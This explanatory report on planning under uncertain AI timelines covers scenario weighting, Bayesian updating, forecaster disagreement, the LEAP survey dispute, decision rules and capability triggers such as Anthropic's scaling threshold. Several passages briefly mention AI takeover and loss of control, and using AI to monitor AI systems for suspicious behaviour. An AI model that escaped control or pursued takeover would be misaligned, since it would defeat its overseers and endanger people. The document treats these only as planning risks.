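| Continued | 45% | 35% | 40% |
| Take-off | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| None of these | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Each column adds up to 100%. An adviser whose total comes to 120% should reconsider the scenarios side by side rather than just scale the figures down.

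Officials who use published forecasts instead of advisers have to check what each forecaster means. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even with one definition, framing the question differently could move the answer by 10 to 15 years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations, and showing the range that contains the middle half of the experts. The officials could do the same with their advisers' estimates and record that the 15% for a take-off is an average of 5% and 25%.

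### Updating the weights

Suppose that in 2027 an outside evaluator confirms that AI chooses most of the experiments at a leading laboratory. The officials estimate how likely this news would be in each scenario, multiply each estimate by the starting weight, and divide each product by the total:

| Scenario | Starting weight | Chance of the signal | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 0.2 | 6% | 15% |
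| Continued | 40% | 0.4 | 16% | 40% |
| Take-off | 15% | 0.8 | 12% | 30% |
| None of these | 15% | 0.4 | 6% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | – | 40% | 100% |

An official who favours the take-off scenario will notice that its probability has doubled, but it is still 70% likely to be false and less likely than continued progress. "The evidence increasingly supports a take-off" would describe the change fairly, but a minister who heard only that sentence might think her officials expected a take-off.

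The official could also overstate the change by comparing her favourite scenario only with its opposite. The signal is four times as likely in a take-off as in the slow scenario, and a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the probability of a take-off from 15% to 41%. But the slow scenario is only one of three alternatives to a take-off. Across all three, weighted by how likely each is, the signal has a 33% chance of appearing. The correct ratio is therefore 0.8 ÷ 0.33, or about 2.4, which raises the probability of a take-off to 30%.

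Even a second, independent signal of the same strength would bring the take-off only to 49%.

The officials should also work out in advance what they would conclude if an evaluator checked and found that people still chose the experiments. The chances of that result under the four scenarios are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6. The slow scenario would rise to 40%, continued progress would stay at 40%, and the take-off would fall to 5%.

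Estimating the chance of a signal in "none of these" is hard, because nobody has described that future. The officials used 0.4, the average for the three named scenarios, so the weight of "none of these" did not change. This is a sensible default for ordinary news, but some news is improbable in every named scenario. If a signal appeared that had a chance of 0.05 in the slow and continued scenarios, 0.1 in a take-off and 0.4 in "none of these", the weight of "none of these" would rise from 15% to 55%, and the officials would need to write some new scenarios.

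The advisers' forecasts also affect how far the officials should trust them. The first adviser's figures implied a 47% chance of the signal and the second's a 33% chance, so the officials should shift their trust from 50% each to about 59% for the first and 41% for the second. Updating separately, the first adviser would now give the take-off a 43% chance and the second would give it 12%. They remain far apart because one signal of this strength is not enough to close the gap between their starting points.

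### Judging every outcome

Giving every scenario a weight might also make people less sure of their favourite. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) tested a similar idea with weather forecasts in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*. They wanted to reduce *overprecision*, where people are too sure they know the answer and so give ranges that are too narrow.

In their first experiment, 103 people in Pittsburgh predicted the city's high temperature a month later. When they gave a range that they were 90% sure of, it contained the actual temperature 74% of the time. The same people also gave a probability to each of nine bands, from below 40 °F to 110 °F or above. The researchers calculated 90% ranges from these probabilities, and 88% of them contained the actual temperature. In a second experiment, about Washington, 29% of the ranges that people gave directly contained the true value,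 compared with 74% of those calculated from bands, which is still well short of 90%. The method widened people's ranges, but the middle of the ranges came no closer to the truth in either experiment.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that people gave some probability even to bands they thought impossible, because the form seemed to require it. This would widen the calculated ranges without changing anyone's mind. In ten studies, they asked people for a best guess about football games or other participants' preferences, and had some of them fill in the bands. They then measured everyone's confidence the same way, with ratings, probabilities and, in some cases, a bet.

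Hu and Simmons found that filling in the bands usually raised people's confidence and sometimes made no difference, although they had expected it to lower confidence. Dividing up the probabilities apparently reinforced what people already believed. They also failed to reproduce another of Haran's findings, that people who had used the bands gave wider ranges when they later returned to the ordinary method.

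Both sets of results can be true, because someone can write down a wide spread of probabilities and then feel surer of her best guess. The ministry should therefore plan with the weights its officials have written down and largely ignore how confident they feel afterwards. Haran's calculated ranges contained the answer more often, which is useful even if the form's design was the reason. However, neither group tested scenarios several years ahead.

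### Toby Ord's broad timelines

The same reasoning applies when the possible outcomes are dates. In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that most people should have broad timelines, which spread their probability over many years, rather than short or long ones.

One of his examples is Kokotajlo's distribution at the time for AGI. It peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that AGI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divided the distribution by American presidential term:

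| When AGI arrives | Chance |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

The next term is the most likely, but there is a 65% chance that it is the wrong one. Someone who planned only for that term would be unprepared if AI came sooner and would miss opportunities if it came later. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood the distribution might summarise it as "you have no idea when it will happen". He admits that this understates the information in the distribution, but prefers it to "four years", which most people would take to mean between three and five.

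Ord's own distribution is wider still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years ahead. It is for the arrival of AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its aims were wrong. Given such a distribution, two people can seem to disagree and both be right, as when one warns that AI could transform the world within a few years and the other replies that 10 to 20 years is more likely.

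Ord argues that a minister shouldn't choose whichever credible date suits her budget. He compares a minister who does to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as usual because experts also find it credible that it won't. Because the date is uncertain, the minister has to consider both early and late dates.

Within eight months, the figures in Ord's example were out of date. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed it down. Their milestone differs slightly from the one in Ord's example, but the probability assigned to the current presidential term would now almost certainly be above 28%. Anyone who had copied Kokotajlo's whole distribution in March would at least have put about a 10% chance on dates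 up to 2027, while someone who had copied only the median would have planned for 2030.

Broad distributions are hard to explain to people who don't think in probabilities. When a reader raised this in the *Broad Timelines* discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out such AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another reader proposed giving the dates by which the event has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of having happened. Either would help a minister more than a single predicted year.

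### When forecasters disagree

Ord argues for a broad range mainly because well-informed people disagree. Someone with a narrow range must think equally capable people are unlikely to see the matter more clearly, although they will about half the time. Ord suggests that averaging the 2023 distributions of the experts Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil would be a reasonable approach.

Ryan Greenblatt accepts that distributions should be wide but doubts that other experts' opinions should change his own much. In the LessWrong discussion of *Broad Timelines*, he gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Allowing for other people's views would make his distribution slightly wider and its median somewhat later, but also raise his probability for very early dates. Another reader argued that Ord should have narrowed his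 range at least to something like Lifland's, because the sources for long timelines were unreliable. Someone replied that Ord's median was only two or three years later than Lifland's.

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of experts. Three forecasters, A, B and C, estimate when AI will match top experts at nearly everything. In the last column, A's estimate has 60% of the weight, B's has 30% and C's has 10%.

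| By the end of | A | B | C | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 40% | 15% | 3% | 19% | 29% |
| 2030 | 55% | 25% | 6% | 29% | 41% |
| 2035 | 70% | 45% | 20% | 45% | 58% |
| 2045 | 85% | 70% | 50% | 68% | 77% |

The median falls in early 2038 with equal weights and in 2033 with unequal weights, a difference of more than four years that could easily change a decision about a computing centre. But the distribution remains broad, with a 29% chance by the end of 2028 and a 23% chance of a date after 2045. Ord's conclusion therefore holds even if some experts deserve more weight. His suggestion of a plain average is harder to defend, because the half-the-time argument applies only to people who are equally good judges.

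The official still needs a reason for the unequal weights. If she began by trusting the three equally and now trusts A six times as much as C, she should be able to name evidence that was six times as likely if A understood the subject better. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* says newcomers can reasonably defer to experts, and examines how much one well-known researcher's past predictions should affect their deference to him. A record is most useful when it covers the same kind of question, and good short-term forecasts, as in the 2022 tournament, are a poor guide to long-term ones. Without better evidence, the official should keep her weights fairly close together.

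She should also check whether the forecasters have borrowed from one another. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimated how quickly AI's boost to programmers' speed was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the boost doubled about every three and a half months, but he used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. An official who averaged all three men's forecasts would therefore count some of Greenblatt's opinion twice. Greenblatt tries to avoid this by publishing figures close to what he believed before adjusting for other people's views.

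Combining several methods raises similar difficulties. In the same update, the AI Futures Project's forecasters used three methods, based on the length of tasks AI can complete, its effect on programmers' speed, and company revenue, and each forecaster weighted them himself. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledged that its members might have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

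His colleague Brendan Halstead adjusted his result in the other direction. The combined model gave a 70% chance that AI would be able to replace a leading company's programmers by January 2030, and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for what the model left out. Like the ministry's "none of these", his adjustment leaves some probability for mistakes nobody has identified.

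### What LEAP asked about rapid and slow progress

Even carefully collected weights can change meaning before they reach the reader. LEAP's first survey described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI could write prize-worthy novels, outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer by itself.

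The survey then asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI's general progress. On average, the experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first reported these figures as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

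Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may put the candidate's chance of victory at 70% or 90%, but almost certainly not at 55%.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separated three questions that people had confused:

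1. How likely is rapid progress?
2. How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common answer in 2030?
3. What share of the panel will answer "rapid"?

The survey asked the third question, but a footnote in the report described the second, and the main text presented the results as answers to the first. At least one respondent, an experienced forecaster, later said he had misread the question.

The share of a panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario can differ greatly from the probability she gives that scenario. Adapting titotal's figures, suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. LEAP scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects, which is 0.23 × 90% plus 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. On the same assumptions, an answer of 23% would imply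 that she gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance. Her answer would match her probability if she expected every panelist to judge correctly, but LEAP did not ask what the experts expected of the panel.

The institute corrected the wording of the report and the post, which now give the 23% as a share of panelists. Its researchers defended the question, saying that they can score a prediction about the panel, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario happened. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, said such a question also helps separate a stubborn expert's own opinion from what he thinks his colleagues will say. He argued that the error had no large effect on the report, because several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings. titotal accepted this last point but replied that an expert who expects rapid progress and one who thinks the panel will answer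 at random could give the same figure.

Bouchard also complained that respondents could not choose "none of these" and that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. A co-author of the report, speaking for himself and not the institute, replied that the wording "best matching" covers progress slower than the slow scenario. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

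On software, at least, the evidence has since shifted towards his view. By February 2026, according to the Government Office for Science, the best AI could complete about half of the test tasks that take people 12 hours. Those tasks are not the same as freelance jobs, and the result does not cover household robots. But Bouchard's criticism of the missing option does not depend on how fast AI has improved since. Someone who expected a complete stall had to give the same answer as someone who expected the slow scenario exactly as written, so the 28% may combine two different beliefs.

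titotal recommends asking experts directly for the probability of each scenario, and then asking them to predict the panel's answers so that the institute has something to score. The institute could learn more by adding "none of these" to the first question and asking anyone who gives it more than a few percentage points to describe the future they have in mind.

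## How to plan for several futures and notice which one is arriving

After the evaluator's report in the earlier example, the ministry's officials gave slow progress a 15% chance, continued progress 40%, a take-off 30% and "none of these" 15%. Continued progress is the most likely future, but a plan that suits it very well can still do badly in the others, which together have a 60% chance.

The officials are considering three ways to spend the same budget. The take-off plan puts all of it into a very large, heavily guarded computing centre now. The continued-progress plan pays for the ordinary research centre due in 2029. The mixed plan pays for half of that centre, an option on the land and grid connection for the rest, and a team that can test AI systems. The officials score what each plan would be worth in each scenario:

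| Plan | Slow (15%) | Continued (40%) | Take-off (30%) | None of these (15%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Continued progress | 4 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 4.1 |
| Mixed | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5.4 |

The *expected value* is the average score, weighted by how likely each scenario is. For the mixed plan it is 0.15 × 4 + 0.40 × 6 + 0.30 × 6 + 0.15 × 4 = 5.4. The mixed plan is second best in the two most likely scenarios, but it has the highest expected value because it scores tolerably well in all four.

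Now suppose the take-off plan would be worth 30 in a take-off instead of 10, perhaps because it would prevent a disaster. Its expected value rises to 9.8, well above the others. The officials still think a take-off is 70% likely not to happen, but they have good reason to prepare for one. With a score of 10, the take-off plan is the best choice only if the chance of a take-off is above 50%. With a score of 30, it is the best choice above about 14%. (Both figures assume that the other scenarios keep their relative weights.)

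High stakes can therefore justify preparing for an unlikely future, but they also create another way for bias to affect the plan. An official who can't persuade her colleagues to raise the chance of a take-off from 30% to 60% can get much the same result by doubling its payoff. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. They also say the harm from preparing too much is easy to overlook, because nobody can count the research that a premature rule prevented. The ministry could ask one group to set the weights and another to set the payoffs, and require a written reason for any score as high as 30.

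### Choosing when people dispute the odds

The officials may not trust their weights enough to base a decision on them. *Minimax regret* is a rule that does without weights. A plan's regret in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best score any plan gets there. The officials choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest:

| Plan | Slow | Continued | Take-off | None of these | Largest regret |
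|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Continued progress | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Mixed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The mixed plan wins again. But if the take-off plan is worth 30 in a take-off, the mixed plan's largest regret rises to 24, and the take-off plan wins because its largest regret is only 6. This rule would choose the take-off plan even if the officials thought a take-off had only a 1% chance, although the plan's expected value would then be about 1.4, against 5.2 for the mixed plan. Whoever writes the scenario with the largest payoffs therefore has most of the influence over the decision.

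Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision making* for problems where people can't agree on the odds. Analysts take a plan, test it against many possible futures, usually on a computer, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably well across many futures, even if it is the best in none of them.

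The ministry can do a simple version by hand. If the officials will accept any score of 4 or more, the take-off plan passes in one scenario, the continued-progress plan in two and the mixed plan in all four. They can also vary the weights. After the evaluator's report, one of the ministry's two advisers put the chance of a take-off at 43% and the other at 12%. The mixed plan has the highest expected value of the three with either adviser's weights (5.6 with the first's and 5.1 with the second's), so their disagreement about a take-off need not delay the decision.

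Mengesha and colleagues found a similar agreement between decision rules when they studied what governments would need in an AI emergency. They rated abilities such as mobilising institutions and containing an AI system already in use, then ranked them under several rules. One rule favoured abilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, and another favoured those with no substitute in the worst scenarios. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except one, which counted only abilities decisive enough to stop a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, and containing a system in use met it in 32%.

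The researchers had rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and they treat the ranking as tentative. Their procedure is still worth copying, because a government that tries several rules first may not need to argue about which is right.

Expected value suits a decision like the ministry's, where officials roughly trust their weights and can put the payoffs on one scale. Minimax regret is most useful when nobody will defend any weights, and even then the officials should check whether an improbable scenario determines the answer. Robust decision making takes more work, but it suits plans that an organisation can revise in stages.

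### A portfolio, or a focus on short timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord recommends something like the mixed plan on a larger scale. He wants governments to give early dates more attention than their probability alone justifies, because the world is least prepared for them. He also wants some people to start projects that take five or ten years to pay off, such as founding a research field or rising through a government department. In his volcano example, the town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes this year, and earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes later.

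Ord once thought there wasn't enough time left for him to write another book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he estimates about a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise expect from it. He accepts a 20% chance of regretting the decision to write it. If a slow project would do three times as much good as the best quick one, it is still worth 2.4 times as much after that discount. Someone who chose the quick project to avoid feeling foolish would give up more than half of the expected benefit.

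In the minimax regret rule, regret means a lost payoff, not a feeling, so Ord's objection to minimising regret doesn't apply to it exactly. But minimising either kind of regret weighs how bad a decision could look afterwards and ignores how likely that is.

Ryan Greenblatt agrees that timelines should be broad but thinks most people should still work on short ones. He argues that if AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on its dangers, the dangers will be greater, and the world will be similar enough to today's for detailed plans to fit. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at long timelines would be if AI comes soon. For example, a team that learns to test AI systems in 2027 can still test them in 2035, but a programme to recruit school pupils into AI safety will do little good by 2027. One reader was less sure that this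 focus is harmless, because AI companies use the same urgency to justify building powerful systems first.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that which timeline to focus on depends on people's goals and what they can contribute. It roughly estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a sudden early change could leave a few people with extreme power. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Experienced researchers who can start at once may well manage that, but donors may not, because it takes time to find good uses for large sums. The note favours focusing on timelines of more than ten years for work on making the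 future better if people stay in control.

These estimates are mostly the researchers' own judgements, so the 30–50% should carry little weight. The distinction between kinds of work is more useful. A ministry has enough staff to prepare one team for 2028 and another for 2040. Ord argues that individuals across the field can likewise specialise, as long as they don't all choose the same date. If Greenblatt is right about transfer, the ministry should begin with whatever serves both teams. Sarma and colleagues list technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination.

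### Testing a policy by writing a story

The mixed plan scored 6 for a take-off, but nobody had to explain how it would work in one. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone with a policy for advanced AI should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether every company and government in the story is acting in its own interest.

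The group gives the example of laws that make AI companies liable for harm. In the world of *AI 2027*, a company has an AI system it doesn't trust and a Chinese rival two months behind. It can carry on and risk losing control, or stop and lose its lead, and the threat of a lawsuit seems unlikely to change its choice. Liability might still help with other problems, such as criminals misusing a public model. Supporters of liability would then have to say how likely that scenario is, and how much they had to change their usual picture of the future to make the policy matter.

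The group found a gap in its plans in the same way. Its members wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could outperform the best programmers. While writing the story, they realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping to the deal, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, and moved that programme up their list of things to do now.

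One reader objected that leaders don't reliably follow their countries' interests and gave President Trump's tariffs as an example. The group replied that the question is only a sanity check. A plan that depends on a president behaving irrationally can pass if its author explains why he probably will.

The official could test the mixed plan by writing a scenario in which a take-off begins in spring 2029 and the ministry uses its option to double the centre. She would then have to say who sells the ministry the chips. Every government would want them by then, and the supplier's own government might block their export, much as the United States suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in 2026. If she concludes that the expansion would probably fail and lowers the mixed plan's value in a take-off from 6 to 1, its expected value falls to 3.9, and the continued-progress plan becomes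 the best of the three. Signing a chip contract in advance might restore the 6.

People are also very likely to prefer a scenario in which their own policy succeeds. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writers may become too confident in their story or too attached to it, and it regards success in one story as a minimum standard for a policy. The official could reduce this risk by asking a colleague who dislikes the plan to write an equally detailed story in which it fails.

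### Signs that tell the scenarios apart

If the officials knew today which scenario was coming, they could pick the best plan for it, and their expected value would be 0.15 × 4 + 0.40 × 8 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.15 × 4 = 7.4. The mixed plan has an expected value of 5.4, so perfect foresight would add 2 points. Real monitoring would add less, and how much less depends on whether the officials watch for the right things.

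Richards Heuer, who spent much of his career at the CIA, developed a method called *analysis of competing hypotheses*. The analyst lists the hypotheses along the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She then works across each row, judging how well the evidence fits each hypothesis, and looks mainly for evidence that counts against one. Heuer compared evidence that fits every hypothesis to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness it is.

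Heuer's tables usually mark evidence as consistent or inconsistent. The officials use probabilities instead, for signs they might see by the end of 2027:

| Sign | Slow | Continued | Take-off | Chance of a take-off after seeing it (now 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model sets a record on a public test | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 30% |
| The largest AI companies spend more on data centres | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 31% |
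| Two leading companies cancel large chip orders | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 11% |
| AI completes projects of several weeks unaided at ordinary firms | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 60% |

(As before, "none of these" gets the average of the other three, weighted by how likely each scenario is, so its own chance stays at 15%. In the last row that average is 0.35, which is also the overall chance of seeing the sign, and 0.30 × 0.7 ÷ 0.35 gives 60%.)

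An official who expects a take-off might read only down the take-off column, find that record scores, higher spending and long projects all fit, and feel that the evidence for it was growing. If she read across the rows, she would see that record scores are almost certain in every scenario, so they don't help her judge which one is arriving. Higher spending helps very little. The ministry could stop tracking both, even though they make up much of the news about AI.

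The last sign would also change the decision, because the chance of a take-off would then be 60%, and with the original payoffs the take-off plan becomes the best choice at 50%. Cancelled chip orders, which have an overall chance of 13.5%, would raise the chance of the slow scenario from 15% to 44% (0.15 × 0.4 ÷ 0.135), and the officials would have to reconsider whether to build at all.

The table is only as good as the probabilities in it, and people who share a favourite scenario may all guess wrongly in the same direction. The officials should fill in the table separately and then discuss the rows where they differ most.

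### RAND's two triggers

A *trigger* is a level of an indicator at which a person or group has agreed in advance to reconsider or act. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for planners to revise the assumptions behind long AI timelines: AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or it has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

AI appears to be close to the first trigger. In February 2026, the best model's time horizon at a 50% success rate was about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. "Several weeks" must mean at least two 40-hour weeks, or 80 hours, which is 2.7 doublings away. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months, so the trend reaches 80 hours around January 2027. Starting from either end of the margin of error instead gives a range from March 2026 to June 2027.

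A later model, Mythos Preview, did not narrow the range much. METR found that it could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without writing longer tasks. The trigger's wording is also ambiguous, because it does not specify how often AI has to succeed or how much help disqualifies it.

Whether AI has reached the second trigger depends on what counts as research. By October, Claude was writing 90% of Anthropic's production code, but Anthropic had written in June that people still supplied the goals. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was close to being able to replace all its research scientists and engineers.

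The same facts can support two answers about whether AI has reached the trigger. In a hypothetical project, a researcher used to spend 60 hours writing code and running experiments and 40 hours choosing the experiments and interpreting the results. AI now does all of the first part and none of the second. The ministry could declare that AI has reached the trigger because it has automated 60% of the old job. But the researcher now spends all her working time on the second part, so she could truthfully report that AI does none of her current work.

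The ministry should therefore rewrite both triggers before adopting them. The first might become: "An outside evaluator reports that an AI system, with no human help after the initial instructions, completes at least half of a set of software projects that take skilled people three weeks." The officials also need to name who will judge whether a trigger has been met. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, until METR's study of Anthropic, details about AI and its risks had come mainly from the companies themselves.

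Sarma and colleagues advise against treating such indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any one of these. People dispute what a threshold means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could foresee. Mengesha and colleagues add that such disputes can stop governments from acting together. Using the indicators to trigger a review avoids some of this trouble. If the ministry has agreed only to meet within 30 days and revise its weights, sceptics have less reason to deny that AI has reached the threshold.

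The right kind of trigger also depends on the policy. Sarma's group would base security measures on what AI can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. A government can wait until job losses show up in the figures before supporting workers, but only if it has already passed the laws and set aside the money, preparations that take years.

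### Anthropic's threshold

AI companies also set triggers for themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and one of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. According to Zinner, this threshold can be met either by a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or by a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would previously have taken two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even further. The policy applies whether Anthropic observes such a doubling or expects one.

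On 10 November 2026, five days after METR reported that progress had roughly doubled, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had published a document in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because that judgment concerned a single model, while the filing concerned where the company's research was heading.

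A good argument for acting on expectations is that by the time test scores show a faster trend, the research behind it is over. If scores lag the research by six months and new safeguards take nine months to build, a company that waits for the scores will have its safeguards 15 months after the acceleration began. At double the old pace, those 15 months bring as much progress as 30 months used to. In a filing on 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had, in the past, recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

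But a trigger based on expectations depends on which scenario a company expects. Two companies with identical data could reach opposite conclusions if one expected its next models to speed up research and the other expected a stall. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's reasoning, because its forecasts for future models were among the material it kept METR from publishing. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

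The official should therefore raise her estimate less if the announcement reflects what the company expects than if it reflects measured results. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic's staff expect rapid progress whatever happens, and would declare the threshold met with probability 0.9 if a take-off is coming and 0.6 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so her estimate rises from 30% to 39%. If the declaration were based on measured results, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, the ratio would be 7 and her estimate would rise to 75%.

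A trigger based on expectations is easier to check if it includes a forecast. For example, Anthropic could treat its threshold as met when its forecasters see at least a 60% chance that the next 12 months will bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate. It could publish that probability, let outsiders score it a year later, and explain what it would do if progress did not double.

The consequences of meeting the threshold are still partly undecided. Anthropic's plans include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and doing more security research. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". So far it has announced that it is evaluating the implications.

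The ministry could use both kinds of trigger. It can reasonably act on expectations for steps that are cheap, slow to complete and easy to reverse, such as hiring evaluators or reserving a grid connection. Before taking an expensive step that it can't undo, such as committing the whole budget to the take-off plan, it should normally wait for evidence that people who favour other scenarios can also see, unless the step would be useless by then.

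### Keeping a record

Zinner could trace how Anthropic's position changed because every dated version of its securities filing remains public. On 26 October the company warned that it might notice an acceleration too late. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom, so a reader who checked only there would have missed the change.

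The ministry needs a similar record of its own thinking. Otherwise, whatever happens by 2030, each official will be able to remember having more or less expected it. The record should be a dated document that nobody edits afterwards. Officials can change their minds by adding a new entry with a reason. The first entry should contain:

- the definition of each scenario, the date for judging it and the name of the person who will judge
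- the weights, and who disagreed with them
- the table of signs, filled in before any of them appear
- the triggers, with their full wording and the agreed response
- for each scenario, the events that would show it was wrong

The officials should copy out the wording of any outside threshold they rely on, because it may change. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

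In the record, a take-off means AI outperforming experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If by the end of 2030 AI writes nearly all software and runs most experiments, but human experts are still better at negotiation, medicine and choosing what to study, the take-off scenario will not have come true, though someone who had backed it might argue that it essentially had. The judge will record continued progress if AI matches most people at most tasks.

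Memory can also make a forecast look better than it was. The officials gave the four scenarios 15%, 40%, 30% and 15%. If continued progress is the outcome, their Brier score, the sum of the squared errors for all four, is 0.50. If they later recall having said 10%, 60%, 20% and 10%, an easy mistake, their score improves to 0.22.

The record should include the payoffs and the reasons for the decision as well as the weights. If progress continues, the mixed plan is worth 6 and the plan the ministry rejected would have been worth 8. An auditor in 2031 could call the difference a waste. From the record, she could see that the officials had put a 30% chance on a future in which the rejected plan was worth nothing, and she could judge whether that was reasonable on the evidence they had in 2027.
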